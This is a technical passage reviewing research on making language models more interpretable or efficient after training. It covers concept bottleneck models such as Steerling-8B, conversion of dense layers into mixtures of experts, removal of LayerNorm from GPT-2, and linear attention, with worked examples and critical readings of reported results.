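A concept score can give the output layer more information than the concept's name suggests. Suppose the predictor gives "complaint about food" a score of 0.90 in reviews by regular customers and 0.93 in reviews by tourists. A reader would take both as a clear yes, but the output layer could use the difference to tell the two groups apart. Training on the final answer rewards any such difference that improves the prediction. Researchers call this leakage, and with hundreds of concepts, the scores can carry a lot of unlabelled information.

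Leakage is hard to notice because the arithmetic remains correct. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Multiplying the variable by its weight would still correctly predict the effect of changing it, but the label would not fully describe what had changed. High accuracy in a concept bottleneck is therefore weak evidence for the concepts unless the designers have prevented leakage.

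The standard precaution is to train the output layer on the correct labels instead of the predicted scores. The small differences are then absent from its training data, so it can't learn to use them. But once the model is in use, the output layer receives predicted scores, which contain errors it wasn't trained to handle.

### Four ways to build the bypass

A model calculates its concept scores from its hidden state, so the scores can't contain more information about the next token than the hidden state, and they usually contain less. The obvious remedy is a bypass, or residual channel, which carries information to the output without going through the concepts.

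Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, compared several designs with an ordinary language model. They trained all the models from scratch on children's stories, using 623 concepts. Each model is tiny, with four layers, a hidden state of 128 entries and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens, and was trained on about 82 million tokens. All the concept models used correct labels in training to prevent leakage. The last column compares how much changing a concept affects the next-token probabilities.

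| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Effect of changing a concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.2 million | Baseline | – |
| Strict bottleneck | 4.9 million | More than 10 times the baseline | Baseline |
| Unrestricted bypass | 9.8 million | Within a small factor of the ordinary model | About a third |
| Isolated bypass | 6.0 million | Lowest of the four concept models | About two thirds |
| Steerling-like | 6.1 million | Within a small factor of the ordinary model | Smallest of the four |

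The strict bottleneck adds more than 2.3 nats to the loss, far more than any of the codebooks. An unrestricted bypass removes most of this increase, but the concepts then have much less influence on the output because the bypass can learn shortcuts. If it can predict sentiment directly from the word "kind", little error remains for the concepts to correct, so training stops improving them.

Barbiero and colleagues themselves propose the isolated design, which avoids this by training the concept part to predict the next token on its own. The bypass learns to correct those predictions, but its training can't change the concept part, so switching off the bypass leaves exactly the model that training without it would have produced. An additional training term encourages the full model to respond to a changed concept as the concept part alone would.

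The Steerling-like model imitates a larger system made by the company Guide Labs. Its low figure in the last column isn't quite comparable with the others, because the researchers changed its concepts by adding vectors to early layers. In another test, suppressing a group of concepts almost eliminated the related words, and adding the concepts raised those words to about the same level as in the strict bottleneck.

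Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models, but their results support a narrower claim. When they switched off the isolated bypass, perplexity returned to the same range as the strict bottleneck's. The bypass, which has no named parts, therefore accounts for most of the difference between a fluent model and a very poor one. The isolated design does keep the concepts useful as controls, which is an advantage over an unrestricted bypass. It also has 43% more parameters than the ordinary model, so the comparison of perplexities somewhat favours it.

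### Steerling, a model trained around concepts

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B with concepts from the start. It is a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters that learns to fill in masked tokens. It generates text in blocks of 64 tokens, using all earlier blocks as context.

Guide Labs first had to create the labels. It used a language model with 24 billion parameters to tag 44 million short passages, then grouped the resulting tags, about 500 million in all, into more than 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad subjects to tones of voice. It trained another model to label the full training text. The company trained Steerling on 1.2 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, followed by 150 billion more with extra code and mathematics.

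The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the output matrix. It rewrites the final hidden state h as

h = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + residual

Each concept contributes its score times a learned vector to the sum. The roughly 101,000 unlabelled concepts learn to represent whatever the labelled ones miss, much as sparse autoencoder features would. During training, Guide Labs randomly removed the residual, which is the remaining difference, so that the model would not depend on it. Training also began with the correct labels in place of the predicted scores but used them less over time, so some opportunity for leakage remained.

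Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The gap reflects the shorter training and the choice of a diffusion model as well as the concepts, and this comparison can't separate the three effects.

Guide Labs ran a better test on smaller models, training them with and without the concept module. The models included diffusion models and ordinary next-token predictors, and their training compute spanned a factor of 1,000. The researchers conclude that the concepts shift the scaling trend by a small fixed amount and that the performance penalty doesn't grow with scale. For the next-token predictors, ten times more compute lowered the loss by about 13% without concepts and 15% with them, so the gap narrowed as compute increased.

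The gap can't keep closing at that rate, or the restricted models would eventually overtake the unrestricted ones. It probably narrows because, as Madsen and colleagues point out, the concept list has the same length at every size, so it makes up 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million and only 4% in Steerling. This puts the smallest concept models at a severe disadvantage that mostly disappears with size. The gap therefore plausibly stays modest in large models, but the trend is a poor guide to its exact size at 8 billion parameters. Steerling's loss was 0.11 nats higher than predicted from the small models, an error that could be as large as the gap itself.

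### How much of Steerling the names explain

Like Ameisen and colleagues' local replacement model, the equation for h is exact only because the residual makes up the difference. Since the output matrix is linear, each term's contribution to a token's score is exact too. Madsen and colleagues recognise that such a decomposition would be practically empty if the residual did most of the work, so they measure its share:

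concept contribution = (|labelled| + |unlabelled|) / (|labelled| + |unlabelled| + |residual|)

Steerling's concept contribution is 87.6%, but the formula counts unlabelled concepts as explained. Suppose the score for "kind" after "the waiter was" consists of 1.2 from labelled concepts, 5.8 from unlabelled ones and 1.0 from the residual. The concept contribution would be 7.0 / 8.0, or 87.5%, although labelled concepts account for only 15% of the score. The published figure is therefore compatible with labelled concepts playing a large role or a very small one.

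Barbiero and colleagues measured whether small changes in Steerling's final vector followed the directions in which the labelled concepts' scores changed. They found that about 500 of the 33,000 labelled concepts accounted for nearly all of the variation. But they excluded the unlabelled concepts, so the result doesn't show how much different concepts contribute in the complete model. Five hundred concepts are also too many for anyone to check by hand. Keeping only the top 16 made the explanation short enough to read, but worsened the predictions.

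The concept predictor's accuracy is hard to judge from its published loss of 0.002. Any one passage contains few of the 33,000 concepts, so a predictor can achieve a low loss by marking nearly all of them absent. If a typical passage had ten concepts, assigning all 33,000 the same fixed probability would already give a loss of 0.0028. In a more informative test, a language model rated how well the tokens each concept promotes match its label. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, so the labels fit reasonably well but far from perfectly.

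### Whether explanations have to be trained in

Madsen and colleagues argue that methods applied after training can't guarantee correct explanations, because ordinary training never requires the model to have the structure those methods are meant to find. Their examples include probes that detect information the model doesn't use and deletions that put the model in a state that never occurred in training. They also cite a 2026 finding by Korznikov and colleagues that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn different features, and that partly random ones score as well on some standard tests.

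Their alternative is to decide what a correct explanation requires and train the model to provide it. First, the explained variables must lie on the path to the output. Second, the explanation must predict the effect of changing them. Third, the changes must be of a kind the model encountered in training. Fourth, the labels must describe the variables accurately. Fifth, the named part must account for enough of the prediction. Steerling satisfies the first two by design because its output is a sum over concepts. Masking satisfies the third for input words because the model has seen masked words throughout training.

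This is a good argument against taking post-hoc explanations on trust, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Researchers can check them one at a time by intervening, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they swapped "spider" for "ant" in Claude. Steerling's guarantee covers only the step from concept scores to output. The transformer layers that produce the scores are as opaque as in any other model, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. Their steering method also falls partly outside the guarantee, because it adds concept vectors to earlier layers, where the simple sum no longer predicts the effect.

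The labels have no guarantee, and leakage or mistakes by the models that assigned them can make them incomplete. Barbiero and colleagues showed how unreliable such labels can be by asking two vision-language models which of two images was redder. The images differed only in how red they were, but the answer sometimes changed when the images swapped places.

### The case for adding concepts later

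Several of Steerling's properties don't depend on training from scratch. Its concept module reads the final hidden state, which a pretrained model also has. Engineers could attach the same module to a pretrained model and fine-tune it to get the same exact sum. They could also mask words during fine-tuning, as one of Steerling's developers did with colleagues in 2024. Madsen and colleagues accept that their requirements apply to fine-tuning, but with weaker guarantees. They reason that fine-tuning can only rearrange the representations that pretraining has shaped.

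That may well be right, but their scaling experiments don't test it, since every model in them was trained from scratch. The four designs that Barbiero and colleagues compared were also trained from scratch. A direct test would give a pretrained model and a new one the same concept list, then compare their performance and the share of their predictions that the named concepts explain.

A little evidence suggests that pretrained models already contain usable concepts. Moondream2, one of the vision-language models, failed to rank images by redness when asked. Barbiero and colleagues then compared its internal vectors for the images with those for a few examples of known redness, and recovered the exact order without training. The vectors therefore encoded redness even though the model answered the question badly. Redness is a very simple concept, though, and one such as sarcasm might be much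 harder to recover.

The strongest reason to retrofit is that it would take far less compute and labeled data. Steerling took about 7.6 × 10²² operations to train. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens would take about 5 × 10¹⁹, or roughly 1/1,600 as many, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The retrofit would need concept labels for a billion tokens instead of more than a trillion. It could also start from one of the models that beat Steerling on benchmarks, so it could lose some performance and still match Steerling.

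How much performance it would lose is uncertain. The codebooks reduced a 410-million-parameter model's performance to that of a 160-million-parameter one, but they restricted every layer, while a concept module restricts only the last step. An isolated bypass could limit the loss further. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did something similar for classifiers in 2023, fitting the concept-based predictor first and then the residual. In a language model, the bypass could learn to restore the original model's predictions in full. Switching it off would then show how well the model can predict text from named concepts alone, a task the small story models did very badly.

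## Dense models divided into experts

A mixture of experts divides a feed-forward layer into separate networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them to process each token. Many of the largest models have this design from the start, which lets them have many parameters but use only some of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.3 billion of them per token. Engineers can also convert a dense model into a mixture of experts after training, which may save compute and might produce parts with distinct jobs.

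### Splitting and copying

Engineers can make experts from a dense layer in two ways. Splitting sorts the layer's neurons into groups and adds a router, so the model keeps all its weights but uses only some of them for each token. Upcycling, which Komatsuzaki and colleagues introduced in 2022, copies the whole layer several times and trains the copies, which gradually diverge. This makes the model larger, and running two copies for a token takes about twice the compute of the original layer.

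Neither step harms the model by itself. A feed-forward layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, so sorting the neurons into k groups gives

F(x) = F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + F_k(x)

and the total is the same however the neurons are grouped. In upcycling, the router multiplies the output of each copy by a weight g. While two copies are still identical,

g₁F(x) + g₂F(x) = (g₁ + g₂)F(x)

which equals the original output if the weights add up to 1. Splitting starts to do damage when the router skips groups, while upcycling changes the model only once the copies start training.

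### Eight neurons in four experts

Suppose a layer has eight neurons, divided into four experts of two, and every neuron has an output weight of 1, so the layer's output is the sum of the activations. The table shows one token. ReLU, the activation function of many older models, sets negative inputs to zero. SiLU, which Llama and Qwen use, is a smooth alternative, x / (1 + e⁻ˣ), that turns negative inputs into small negative outputs.

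| Expert | Inputs to its neurons | After ReLU | After SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 2.86, 0.73 |
| B | −2, −1 | 0, 0 | −0.24, −0.27 |
| C | −4, −0.5 | 0, 0 | −0.07, −0.19 |
| D | 2, −3 | 2, 0 | 1.76, −0.14 |

With ReLU, the layer outputs 6. Experts B and C contribute nothing, so running only A and D also gives exactly 6 with half the computation. This depends on which of the 105 ways to divide eight neurons into four pairs is used. If the three active neurons were in three different experts, no two experts would include them all.

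With SiLU, the full layer outputs 4.44, but A and D alone give 5.21, which is 17% too high. The four skipped activations are small, but here they all have the same sign and add up. Current models also multiply each activation by a second number calculated from the hidden state, so a neuron with a small activation can still affect the output a lot. If that number were 10 for the second neuron in B, its activation of −0.27 would become −2.7, almost as large as the strongest activation in the table.

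### The first conversions

In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied T5, a family of Google models that use ReLU. They found that most inputs activated less than 10% of the neurons in a layer, compared with about 50% in a model with random weights. The larger models were sparser. In the version with 3 billion parameters, 80% of inputs activated less than 3% of the neurons.

To group neurons that fire together, they counted how strongly each pair was active on the same inputs:

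co-activation(n, m) = sum of hₙhₘ over all inputs where both are positive

The two neurons in expert A would score 3 × 1 = 3 for the token in the example. A graph algorithm then divided the neurons into equal groups of 32 with strong connections inside each group. The router has to select experts before the layer runs, so the researchers trained a small network to predict the total activation of each expert. Training took several minutes per layer on one GPU.

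Using 10–30% of the feed-forward weights preserved more than 95% of the original performance on several language tasks. With 25% of the weights, the models ran twice as fast on a CPU but only 1.2 times as fast on a GPU. The models were fine-tuned for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, which may need fewer neurons than writing open-ended text. The conversion also relied on activations of exactly zero, which SiLU doesn't produce.

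### Evidence for specialised groups

Neurons that fire together don't necessarily do the same job, so researchers also need to test what happens when they disable them. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues did this in 2025. They first adapted a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas, which compares responses to sentences with responses to lists of made-up words. In 18 language models, they located units that responded more strongly to sentences. Disabling those units caused severe problems on language tasks, whereas disabling random units did not. The same approach found groups of units for reasoning and social understanding in some models but not in others.

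The arithmetic neurons that Naganna and colleagues found in Llama are another such group, and they work across formats. Such groups help a model divided into experts only if different tokens need different neurons. One way to check is to compare a converted model with a pruned one, which uses the same reduced set of neurons for every token, as *DOT-MoE* (Bamba, Chavan and colleagues, 2026) does for Qwen2.5-7B. Without any training of the original weights, the converted model averaged 63.3% on six benchmarks with 3.34 billion active parameters, while the best pruned model averaged 55.6% with 3.67 billion. The choice of neurons for each token therefore matters, although the pruned model also permanently lost any information stored in the removed neurons.

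Superposition is a reason to expect only rough groups of neurons, since a single neuron can contribute to several unrelated features. Whichever expert gets that neuron, some tokens that need it will probably go to other experts.

### How to group the neurons of a current model

Since 2021, researchers have tried several ways to split models that use SiLU. LLaMA-MoE (2024) assigned neurons to experts at random and relied on extensive further training. Its successor estimated each neuron's importance from activations and gradients. CMoE (2025) grouped neurons that fire together, and ToMoE (2025) treated the problem as a kind of pruning that changes with each token.

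Bamba and colleagues argue that these groupings ignore part of what determines the layer's output. A neuron's effect depends on both its activation and its output weights, so two neurons that always fire together may push the hidden state in unrelated directions. When they tested single layers, the earlier methods they compared had 2 to 41 times the squared error of their own method, DOT-MoE.

DOT-MoE learns the grouping and the router together. For the toy layer, it would keep a table with a row for each of the eight neurons and a column for each of the four experts. Each entry measures how well a neuron suits an expert. The Sinkhorn–Knopp procedure rescales the rows and columns in turn until every row adds up to 1 and every column to 2, because each neuron goes to one expert and each expert gets two neurons. The method then rounds the table to definite assignments. Rounding blocks the gradients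 that training needs, so the method runs the model with the rounded table and calculates gradients as if it had used the unrounded one.

The researchers divided each layer of LLaMA-3-8B into 112 experts of 128 neurons each. For each token, 28 of a layer's experts run. Learning the grouping and the router took less than three hours on eight GPUs. The original weights stayed frozen, and the training objective included self-distillation.

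### Neurons kept and tokens of recovery

The table gives average accuracy on the six benchmarks, before and after fine-tuning all the weights on 1.2 billion tokens.

| Model | Method | Neurons active | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | CMoE | 25% | 41.8% | 64.7% | 79.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | DOT-MoE | 25% | 59.8% | 67.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CMoE | 25% | 40.3% | 64.1% | 80.6% |
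| Qwen2.5-7B | DOT-MoE | 25% | 63.3% | 67.2% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DOT-MoE | 50% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 80.6% |

Keeping half the neurons instead of a quarter reduces Qwen's initial performance drop from 17.3 points to 8.3. Fine-tuning then recovers only 1.1 points, so most of the remaining drop isn't easy to reverse.

Training on more tokens after the conversion recovers more of the lost performance, but with diminishing returns. LLaMA-3 lost 19.6 points in the conversion, and training on 1.2 billion tokens recovered 8.0 of them. Training on 7 billion recovered 11.2, so almost six times as much data added only 3.2 points. Bamba and colleagues leave runs of around 100 billion tokens to future work. They also didn't fine-tune the original dense models as a control.

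Fine-tuning also removes most of the gap between the two grouping methods. DOT-MoE started 18 points ahead of CMoE on LLaMA-3 and 23 ahead on Qwen, but after 1.2 billion tokens it was only about 3 points ahead on each. This suggests that the initial groups don't have to match the model's natural divisions very well, because neurons can adapt to the experts they are in. A good grouping still reduces the training needed. For LLaMA-2-7B, which has the same design, LLaMA-MoE's random groups had a reported average of 34.9% after 1.2 billion tokens, below the 37.5% expected from guessing.

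Guessing also affects DOT-MoE's main claim, that it retains 90% of performance with half the active parameters. Qwen with half its neurons active scores 91% as high as the original, but 83% when only accuracy above guessing is counted. That version also uses 62% of the model's parameters per token, because the attention layers always run. Results differ widely between the tests being averaged. After the same fine-tuning, LLaMA-3 with a quarter of its neurons dropped only from 96.2% to 94.2% on SciQ, a set of science questions, but from 58.3% to 42.4% on the harder ARC-Challenge.

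### Rewiring a model that already has experts

In *Breaking Routing and Inter-Device Dependencies in Mixture-of-Experts*, Zarka, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured the damage done by a different kind of conversion, and its repair. Their design, BRAID, changes the order of computation in a model that already has experts, usually spread over several GPUs. Normally the GPUs wait while tokens travel to their experts and back. BRAID lets them calculate attention during that time.

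Write h for the hidden state before the previous block's experts have added their output, and y for the hidden state afterwards. An ordinary block reads y, adds attention's output and passes the result to the router and the experts. A BRAID block calculates

next h = y + attention(h)

next y = next h + experts(y), chosen by a router that reads h

Attention therefore no longer receives what the previous experts added, and the experts no longer receive what attention has just added. The router receives neither. This change made Qwen3-30B-A3B up to 1.29 times as fast at processing a prompt and up to 1.37 times as fast at generating text.

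Zarka and colleagues converted the upper half of the layers in OLMoE-1B-7B-Instruct, an open model that uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks fell from 74.6% to 60.2%. Fine-tuning all the weights for two passes over about 206 million tokens of instructions and answers then raised accuracy to 70.2%, recovering about 69% of the loss.

Much of that recovery came from one test. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 81.4% to 44.9%, which is worse than guessing, then rose to 81.7% after fine-tuning. The damaged model may have favoured one of the two answers, which a little training can fix. On the other eight tests, fine-tuning recovered about 57% of the loss. The HellaSwag score fell from 82.3% to 66.8% and recovered only to 73.9%.

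The original OLMoE didn't receive the same fine-tuning, so the conversion may have reduced performance by more or less than the remaining 4.4 points. The researchers controlled for this with two smaller models of their own. They converted half the layers, then trained the converted and unconverted versions on about 10% as many tokens as in the original pretraining. The table shows loss on held-out text.

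| Model | Original | Original, trained further | Converted | Converted, trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion parameters | 2.744 | 2.726 | 2.932 | 2.768 |
| 2.5 billion parameters | 2.345 | 2.319 | 2.416 | 2.352 |

The larger model recovered 90% of its lost performance when measured against the untouched original. When the original was given the same extra training, the figure fell to 54%, and the remaining gap was 0.033 nats.

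Training the larger model as a BRAID model from the start increased the loss by just 0.011 nats, even though every layer had the new design. Most of the remaining gap therefore seems to come from changing the design late rather than from the design itself, and longer training might close it.

### Whether experts can have names

Experts would help people understand a model if each had a function that someone could name. In an ordinary mixture of experts, these functions tend to be narrow. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) grouped tokens by the experts that the router considered for them and used Claude Code to describe each group. For a standard model, the descriptions included "prepositions" and "definite articles". A single document used most of the experts, because nearly every document contains prepositions and articles.

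One solution is to assign each expert's job in advance. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025), by AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, turns the layers of a pretrained model into four experts, for language, logic, social understanding and knowledge of the world. These correspond to networks in the human brain, and training encourages each expert to specialise in its assigned job. Removing an expert lowered performance on benchmarks related to its job, so the names at least partly describe what the experts do. People can also steer the model's answers by emphasising one expert over another. But four names can't describe much of what a language model does, and each expert is still a large network with no named parts.

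Wang and colleagues got broader specialisation without choosing any topics. During pretraining, their model EMO averages the router's scores over a document and uses the average to select a pool of experts. The router must then pick the experts for every token in that document from the pool. Since a document usually has one subject, experts that serve the same subject learn to work together. The pool's size varies at random so that the model doesn't depend on a particular size.

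Training a mixture of experts usually includes a penalty for using some experts much more than others. If the penalty covers only a few documents at a time, it pushes the model to spread each document's tokens across all the experts. EMO needs the opposite, so it applies the penalty across many documents at once.

EMO's token groups had descriptions such as "health, medical & wellness" and "news reporting". Each description applies to a pattern across many experts, so someone looking at a single expert might still be unable to say what it does.

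### Removing experts

A stricter test of modularity is to remove most of the experts and see whether the model can still do one kind of task. EMO has 14 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer, of which 8 run for each token. For each subject in MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues kept the experts the router ranked highest on a few sample questions and deleted the rest.

With 25% of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and a standard model with the same architecture and training data lost about 10. With 12.5%, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15. Both models scored only around 42% on MMLU to begin with, and guessing gives 25%, so a loss of 10 points removes more than half of the standard model's advantage over guessing.

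The researchers say the complete EMO model matches the standard one, but it scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four of five test suites. The small subsets are also only good at particular subjects. On MMLU's miscellaneous questions, a subset of 32 experts did worse than a model trained from scratch with 32 experts. Wang and colleagues left this category out of their averages because, they say, it isn't a specific subject, and they see the result as further evidence that the experts specialise.

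Their most useful experiment for retrofitting started with a standard model pretrained on 1 trillion tokens. They made it more modular by training it on 50 billion more with EMO's document pools. The table shows accuracy on MMLU.

| Experts kept | EMO from the start | EMO's method added late |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 42.3% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 38.8% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 35.4% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 32.1% |

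The late version lost 3.5 points when only a quarter of the experts remained, compared with 1.4 for EMO and roughly 10 for the standard model. About 5% more training therefore gave most of the benefit at that size. With fewer experts, the late version fell further behind EMO, so pretraining for modularity still had a clear advantage. The researchers say the late version shows signs of modularity and leave further study for later.

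How often the router uses an expert is a poor guide to whether the model needs it. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models*, did the reverse conversion, turning a model with experts into a dense one. In each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they kept eight of the 128 experts, which have 768 neurons each, and joined them into one dense layer of 6,144 neurons that always runs. They then trained the smaller model to match the original's predictions.

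The most frequently used experts often did nearly the same thing, so keeping all of them wasted space. The best method chose important experts with different outputs, and its average accuracy was 5.7 points higher than the worst method's. Such redundancy also complicates tests that remove one expert. If performance doesn't change, the expert may still have a clear job that another expert also does.

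### Training experts separately

If experts were independent modules, one team could improve a model's mathematics while another improved its code, and neither would affect the other's work. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, tried this with upcycling. They started with a dense 7-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions and added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety.

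Each new expert trains next to a frozen copy of the original model's feed-forward layers, called the anchor. The mathematics and code experts train first on large amounts of text from their subjects, then on example answers, and finally on problems with answers that a program can check. The tool use and safety experts train only on example answers. The researchers then combine the anchor and the four experts in one model, average any shared layers that have changed, and train a router on 5% of the example answers.

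The combined model averaged 49.1 across seven categories of tests, up from 31.3 for the original. A single dense model retrained on all the new examples and practice problems averaged 47.8. Repeating the earlier large-scale training on text as well raised this to 50.5, but that requires an older checkpoint and all the data.

Adding or replacing experts had fairly little effect on performance in other areas. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other score dropped by more than 0.5. The mathematics score was 57.9 with only the anchor and the mathematics expert, and fell to 56.2 after the researchers added the other three experts.

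Morrison and colleagues claim that updating an expert with their method doesn't degrade existing abilities. That is a reasonable description of these upgrades, but the original model's chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7 over the whole process. It fell only to 43.9 in the model retrained on examples and practice problems.

The damage was worse when an expert was trained only on examples from its own subject. A mathematics expert trained this way raised the mathematics score from 23.6 to 33.6, but the chat score fell to 15.7 and the overall average fell from 31.3 to 25.8. Adding general examples to the training data raised chat to 40.9 and mathematics further, to 41.9. A tool use expert trained only on tool use nearly halved the scores for mathematics and code. All these models included the frozen anchor, so keeping the old weights was not enough to preserve the old behaviour. A new expert's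 output still goes into the same hidden state as the anchor's, whatever the question is about.

The experts also couldn't learn everything by changing only their own layers. When the researchers froze the model's token embeddings and output matrix, the tool use expert scored 20.3 instead of 46.4, because it couldn't learn the new tokens that mark a call to a tool. Practice on mathematics problems produced almost no improvement until the researchers also let the attention layers change. Two separately trained experts can therefore need different versions of the same shared layer, and the combined model uses the average of those versions.

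The full model runs all five experts for every token, so its router only sets how much weight each one gets. Running fewer would save compute, but performance depends heavily on how many run.

| Experts run per token | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dense model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| 1 | 31.1 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 31.6 | 86.5 |
| 2 | 38.8 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 44.5 | 91.9 |
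| 3 | 36.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 42.2 | 93.3 |
| 4 | 48.2 | 55.1 | 48.5 | 42.6 | 94.5 |
| 5 | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

Two experts should be enough for a mathematics problem, since a model with only the anchor and the mathematics expert scored 57.9. The five-expert model scores only 23.4 when it runs two experts per token. The router may be choosing the wrong pair, or averaging the shared layers may have left the mathematics expert dependent on the others. Morrison and colleagues suggest better routing as the next step. Forcing the five-expert model to use the anchor and the mathematics expert on every mathematics problem would test the first explanation directly. If the score returned to about 57, the router's choices would explain the drop.

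## Normalisation, attention and tokenizers replaced after training

Some retrofits replace a standard part of the transformer, whereas splitting a layer into experts keeps its neurons and changes only which of them run. These retrofits replace the divisor in normalisation with a constant, attention with a running summary, or tokens with bytes. None of them gives the model symbols or named concepts. But researchers have tested several of them against a control with the same extra training, so they provide some of the most direct evidence on what recovery training can repair.

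### Four ingredients of recovery

*Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) converted a 7-billion-parameter model from tokens to bytes. Its first author, Benjamin Minixhofer, names four ingredients of a successful retrofit, based on his experience. The altered model should learn from the original model's predictions (self-distillation), and the change should be gradual. The new part should be able to do whatever the old part did (matched expressivity), and the training text should include examples of everything the model should stay good at (data coverage).

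This is a practitioner's judgement, and the four ingredients are not independent. For instance, self-distillation can only preserve behaviour on the kinds of text in the recovery data. The experiments also support some ingredients better than others.

### Weaning GPT-2 off LayerNorm

Interpretability researchers dislike LayerNorm because it prevents them from calculating one component's effect without knowing what the rest of the model did. LayerNorm divides the hidden state by its standard deviation σ, so if an attention head adds a large vector to the hidden state, σ rises and the other components' contributions shrink in the next layer's input. Researchers usually treat σ as a constant, which is only an approximation.

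Baroni and colleagues made it true by replacing σ with its average value. Doing this everywhere at once damages GPT-2 beyond repair, so they removed the normalisations in sequence:

1. They fine-tuned the intact model briefly.
2. They removed the normalisation before each feed-forward layer, from the first layer to the last, with some training after each removal.
3. They did the same for the inputs to attention, treating the path to the queries and keys separately from the path to the values.
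4. They removed the final normalisation before the output matrix.

For GPT-2 Small, that makes 37 removals in 300 training steps. An extra term in the loss also penalised differences in σ between tokens:

L_aux = λ · average of (σ − σ̂)²

Here σ̂ is the average σ over ordinary tokens, excluding the first token and end-of-text markers. If every token had the same σ, dividing by a constant would give exactly the same result as LayerNorm. The extra term therefore makes each removal a smaller change. An early version of the method without this term worked on GPT-2 Small but failed on the larger models.

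The steps can apparently be larger than this. In some runs, the researchers could remove the feed-forward normalisations, or those for queries and keys, from all layers at once. Only the value path always needed pauses, and gradients most often exploded and ruined a run when its normalisations were removed.

On web text, the converted GPT-2 Small had a loss 0.07 nats higher than its fine-tuned control, and the three larger sizes had losses 0.01 to 0.03 nats higher than theirs. Baroni and colleagues expected longer fine-tuning to close the gap, but it stayed about the same. Converting the models slowly allowed the conversion to succeed, but some other limitation must explain the remaining gap.

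### How GPT-2 used the division

A constant probably can't do everything that σ did. GPT-2's last feed-forward layer contains "confidence neurons", which write large vectors that directly change all the output scores by about the same amount. These vectors also raise σ, so the final normalisation brings the scores closer together.

Suppose only two tokens are possible and their scores differ by 2, so the leading token has a probability of 88%. If a confidence neuron doubles the divisor σ, the difference falls to 1 and the probability to 73%. If the divisor is fixed, the neuron can't lower the probability this way. Baroni and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Medium by replacing the activations of the three strongest confidence neurons with their averages. This raised the original model's loss but did not change the loss of the model without LayerNorm.

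The altered model is also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions, a measure of how widely they spread over tokens, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. The researchers suspect that losing the confidence neurons is only part of the cause. This is still a fairly clear case of mismatched expressivity, and more training didn't fix it.

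### Whether the analysis became easier

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small made direct logit attribution exact. This common method estimates how much a component contributes directly to a token's score. It passes the component's output through the final normalisation and the output matrix, with σ held at its recorded value. With LayerNorm, the estimates for attention heads differed from the true direct effects by 49% of the average effect.

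Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping an activation, was no more accurate without LayerNorm. This was surprising because researchers had often blamed LayerNorm for the method's errors, and it suggests that the errors come from the model's other nonlinear parts.

The altered models also work differently inside. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token's hidden state grows to a length of about 3,600, several times that of other tokens. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention also falls, from 55.3% to 45.3%. The exact attributions therefore describe a somewhat different network from the original. Baroni and colleagues suggest that their models can stand in for the originals in research, but only with caution.

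### Attention with a fixed memory

Replacing attention is harder, because the usual substitutes can't do everything that attention does. For a query q, ordinary attention calculates

output = Σ exp(q · kⱼ) vⱼ / Σ exp(q · kⱼ)

summed over the current and all earlier tokens j, with keys k and values v. The model must store every key and value, and each new token takes more work than the last. Linear attention removes the exponential. In its simplest form, the output is

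Σ (q · kⱼ) vⱼ = q · S, where S = Σ kⱼ vⱼ

The model can update S by adding one term per token and then discard the key and value. Each token takes the same amount of computation, however long the text is. State-space layers such as Mamba also keep a state of fixed size, with learned rules for what to retain.

A fixed state can hold only so much. Suppose keys have two entries, values are single numbers, and a text states three facts:

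| Key | Value | S afterwards | Answer to the query (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 5 | (5, 0) | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 7 | (5, 7) | 5 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 9 | (11.3, 13.3) | 11.3 |

The third fact has corrupted the first, and a bigger state would only delay this problem. Ordinary attention still stores the 5 separately and can retrieve it almost exactly if the query is large enough, because the exponential then gives nearly all the weight to the best match.

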